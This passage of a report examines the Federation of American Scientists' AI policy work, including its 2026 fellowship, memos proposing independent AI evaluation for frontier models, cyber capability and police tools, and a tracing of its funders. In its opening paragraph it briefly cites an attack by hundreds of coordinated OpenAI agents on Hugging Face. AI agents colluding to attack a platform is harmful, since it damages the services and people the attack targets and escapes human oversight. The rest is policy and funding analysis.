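FAS announced the fellows on 26 October 2026 and said it had chosen them from 3,700 applicants. If this group is about as small as the first, FAS accepted fewer than one in 500. Their projects include improving how the government evaluates frontier models, strengthening protections against biological threats, and building a workforce to keep AI systems safe, according to FAS's *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026). FAS cites events earlier in the year as a reason for urgency, including an attack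 by hundreds of OpenAI agents acting together on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The fellows are due to publish their memos in February 2027, so it is too early to judge the results.

### Who should check AI systems?

People who rely on an AI system often have no independent evidence that it is safe. Three of FAS's 2026 memos address this problem in different settings.

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, is the most ambitious of FAS's AI policy papers. Today AI companies either test their own models or choose the outside firm that tests them. A firm that needs repeat business from AI companies has a reason not to upset them. Garcia and Siegel Singh contrast this with financial auditing, where an independent board, overseen by the government, accredits the auditors.

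They propose a federal clearinghouse to stand between AI companies and auditors. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The clearinghouse sets minimum standards and accredits the auditing firms that meet them.
2. AI companies that opt in pay fees, which finance the auditors and help new firms enter the market.
3. The clearinghouse decides which auditor gets each job, so the AI company can't pick a lenient one.
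4. The auditor evaluates the model, and the government oversees the auditor.

Garcia and Siegel Singh want Congress to give federal agencies a role in supervising private auditors. It would be simpler for an agency to test the models itself, but they prefer supervision because, they argue, recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened agencies' expertise and independence. *Loper Bright* ended the rule that courts should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to fire the heads of independent agencies.

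This only partly solves the problem. A president who can put pressure on an agency could presumably put pressure on a federal clearinghouse too. The fees are voluntary, so a company expecting a bad result could stay out unless a law, an insurer or its customers pushed it to join. But assigning the auditors would remove a conflict of interest, even though the industry would still pay for the system.

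It is unclear whether any bill, agency rule or budget has taken up the proposal. FAS published it on 28 September 2026, so Congress has had little time to respond. Outside assessment was already a popular idea. Two weeks earlier, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) had surveyed proposals from Congress, the states, the executive branch and industry. If Congress creates something like the clearinghouse, it will be difficult to say how much FAS contributed.

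The executive branch could carry out the second memo's proposal with its existing powers. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattack and defence. Developers of models that reach a secret threshold are asked to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Mingyan Liu argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that this leaves nobody outside the process to catch mistakes.

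Liu wants the Defense Department to bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities, and they do not depend on AI companies for money because their contracts restrict outside work. They would be less independent of the government, since the Defense Department sponsors several of them and also includes the NSA. Liu also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to publish criteria for who counts as a trusted partner.

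The third memo, *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), written by Jon Peha for the Day One Project, proposes that the Justice Department's research arm evaluate AI tools for police and share what it learns. Some companies say their tools can cut the time officers spend on reports by 80% to 90%. But a mistake in a report could lead to charges against an innocent person, and most of the country's more than 18,000 law enforcement agencies lack the expertise to judge the products. Each police department would still decide whether to use them. The memo shows that FAS's AI work still extends well beyond catastrophic risk.

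### The funders who are known

Donors other than Open Philanthropy have funded, or planned to fund, parts of FAS's AI work and the Day One Project. The main records are the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024), the Ford Foundation's *Core support for the Day One Project policy accelerator*, and the websites of the Carnegie Corporation of New York and Giving Green, which recommends climate charities.

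| Funder | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Foundation | September 2020 | $300,000 | Day One Project and technical capacity in government |
| FTX Future Fund | May 2022 (reported) | $1 million | Immigration and AI policy |
| Carnegie | June 2024 | Not stated | AI and nuclear command and control |
| Future of Life Institute | September 2024 | $1.5 million | AI and global risk |
| Carnegie | September 2025 | Not stated | Whether new technology could expose hidden nuclear launchers |
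| Giving Green Fund | October 2025 (planned) | Not stated | AI and clean energy |

The Future of Life Institute grant is the easiest to trace to the work it funded. The institute's *Federation of American Scientists (FAS)* (2025) gives the same amount and purpose for the grant as FAS does. FAS's *AI x Global Risk Nexus Project* lists six workshop memos, published between June 2025 and March 2026, on subjects including nuclear weapons, biological risks, cybersecurity and the armed forces. The final report, *Converging Risks*, followed in May 2026. FAS (2026) named the institute as its partner when it presented the report at a gala in Washington.

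Carnegie's 2024 grant is for FAS's Nuclear Information Project, which is studying how nuclear-armed states control their weapons and what role AI might play. This work overlaps with the Future of Life Institute's project, so readers can't always tell who funded a publication from its topic alone.

Ford's grant supported the Day One Project in its early years. But it ended in July 2022, almost two years before the AI legislation sprint, and it is weak evidence of who paid for the AI memos. Giving Green's planned grant came after FAS had held its AI and clean energy sprint, so it probably did not fund that sprint either.

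The FTX grant is the most doubtful. The FTX Future Fund was a philanthropy backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt in November 2022, about six months after the reported award. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. It is unclear whether FAS had received any of the $1 million by then. FAS's revenue for that year doesn't show whether it had, because revenue can include money promised but not yet paid.

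### Who pays for the AI safety fellowship?

FAS's two calls for applicants do not name a funder, and neither do Stephenson and colleagues in presenting the first group's memos. The Future of Life Institute could plausibly have funded the first group. FAS said that the institute's grant would pay for "policy sprints and fellows" as well as workshops and research, and the fellowship took place while the grant was running. One fellow's memo was about AI in nuclear command, a central subject of the institute's project. But FAS could have meant other fellows, and it ran the fellowship with Aspen, which may also have contributed money.

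The institute is less likely to have funded the 2026 group, because its project with FAS ended in May 2026, four months before that fellowship began. But the institute or any other donor could have made a new grant.

FAS has advertised a one-year post for an AI safety manager, who will work on the fellowship and may help write progress reports for funders. Any extension depends partly on "continued funding availability". This suggests that FAS pays for at least some of its AI safety work with temporary grants.

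The fellowship's funding is also hard to trace because the amounts are small. Stipends for the six fellows in 2025 came to $30,000, much less than the $75,000 to $90,000 salary FAS is offering the new manager. FAS could have paid the stipends from part of a larger grant or from its general funds, and neither would necessarily leave a public record mentioning the fellowship.

### Testing the link with Open Philanthropy

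The strongest evidence that Open Philanthropy paid for a piece of FAS's work is FAS crediting it as a funder. Without a credit, a link is plausible if a known grant matches the work in both purpose and dates. An overlap in dates alone is very weak evidence, because FAS has many donors at any one time.

| FAS's work | Known credit to Open Philanthropy? | Does a grant's purpose match? | Do that grant's dates overlap? |
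|---|---|---|---|
| Study of visas for AI experts, 2019–2021 | None | Yes, immigration | For about five months |
| AI legislation sprint, 2024 | None | For one memo, on visas | Yes |
| AI safety fellowship, 2025 | None | Possibly, AI fellowships | No |
| AI and global risk project, 2024–2026 | None | In part, biosecurity | No |
| AI safety fellowship, 2026–2027 | None | Possibly, AI fellowships | No |
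| Clearinghouse memo, 2026 | None | No | No matching grant |

The 2024 sprint memo that best matches Open Philanthropy's second immigration grant proposes a visa for founders of AI companies whose technology has both civilian and military uses. The grant ran from February 2023 to about February 2025, and FAS had long worked on visas for startup founders. But FAS found the sprint's authors through an open call and paid them a stipend, so the grant may not have paid for this memo. The FTX money, if it arrived, would fit the memo's subject equally well.

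Good Ventures' payments for fellows working on AI and biosecurity probably did not fund the two fellowships. Good Ventures made those payments between July 2022 and June 2023, at least 18 months before the first AI safety fellowship began, and they probably funded people working in federal agencies.

The Open Philanthropy Action Fund's unexplained payment of $658,850 in 2023 is harder to rule out as a source of funding. If it was for AI policy and FAS spent it over two years, it could have supported the legislation sprint and perhaps the start of the first fellowship.
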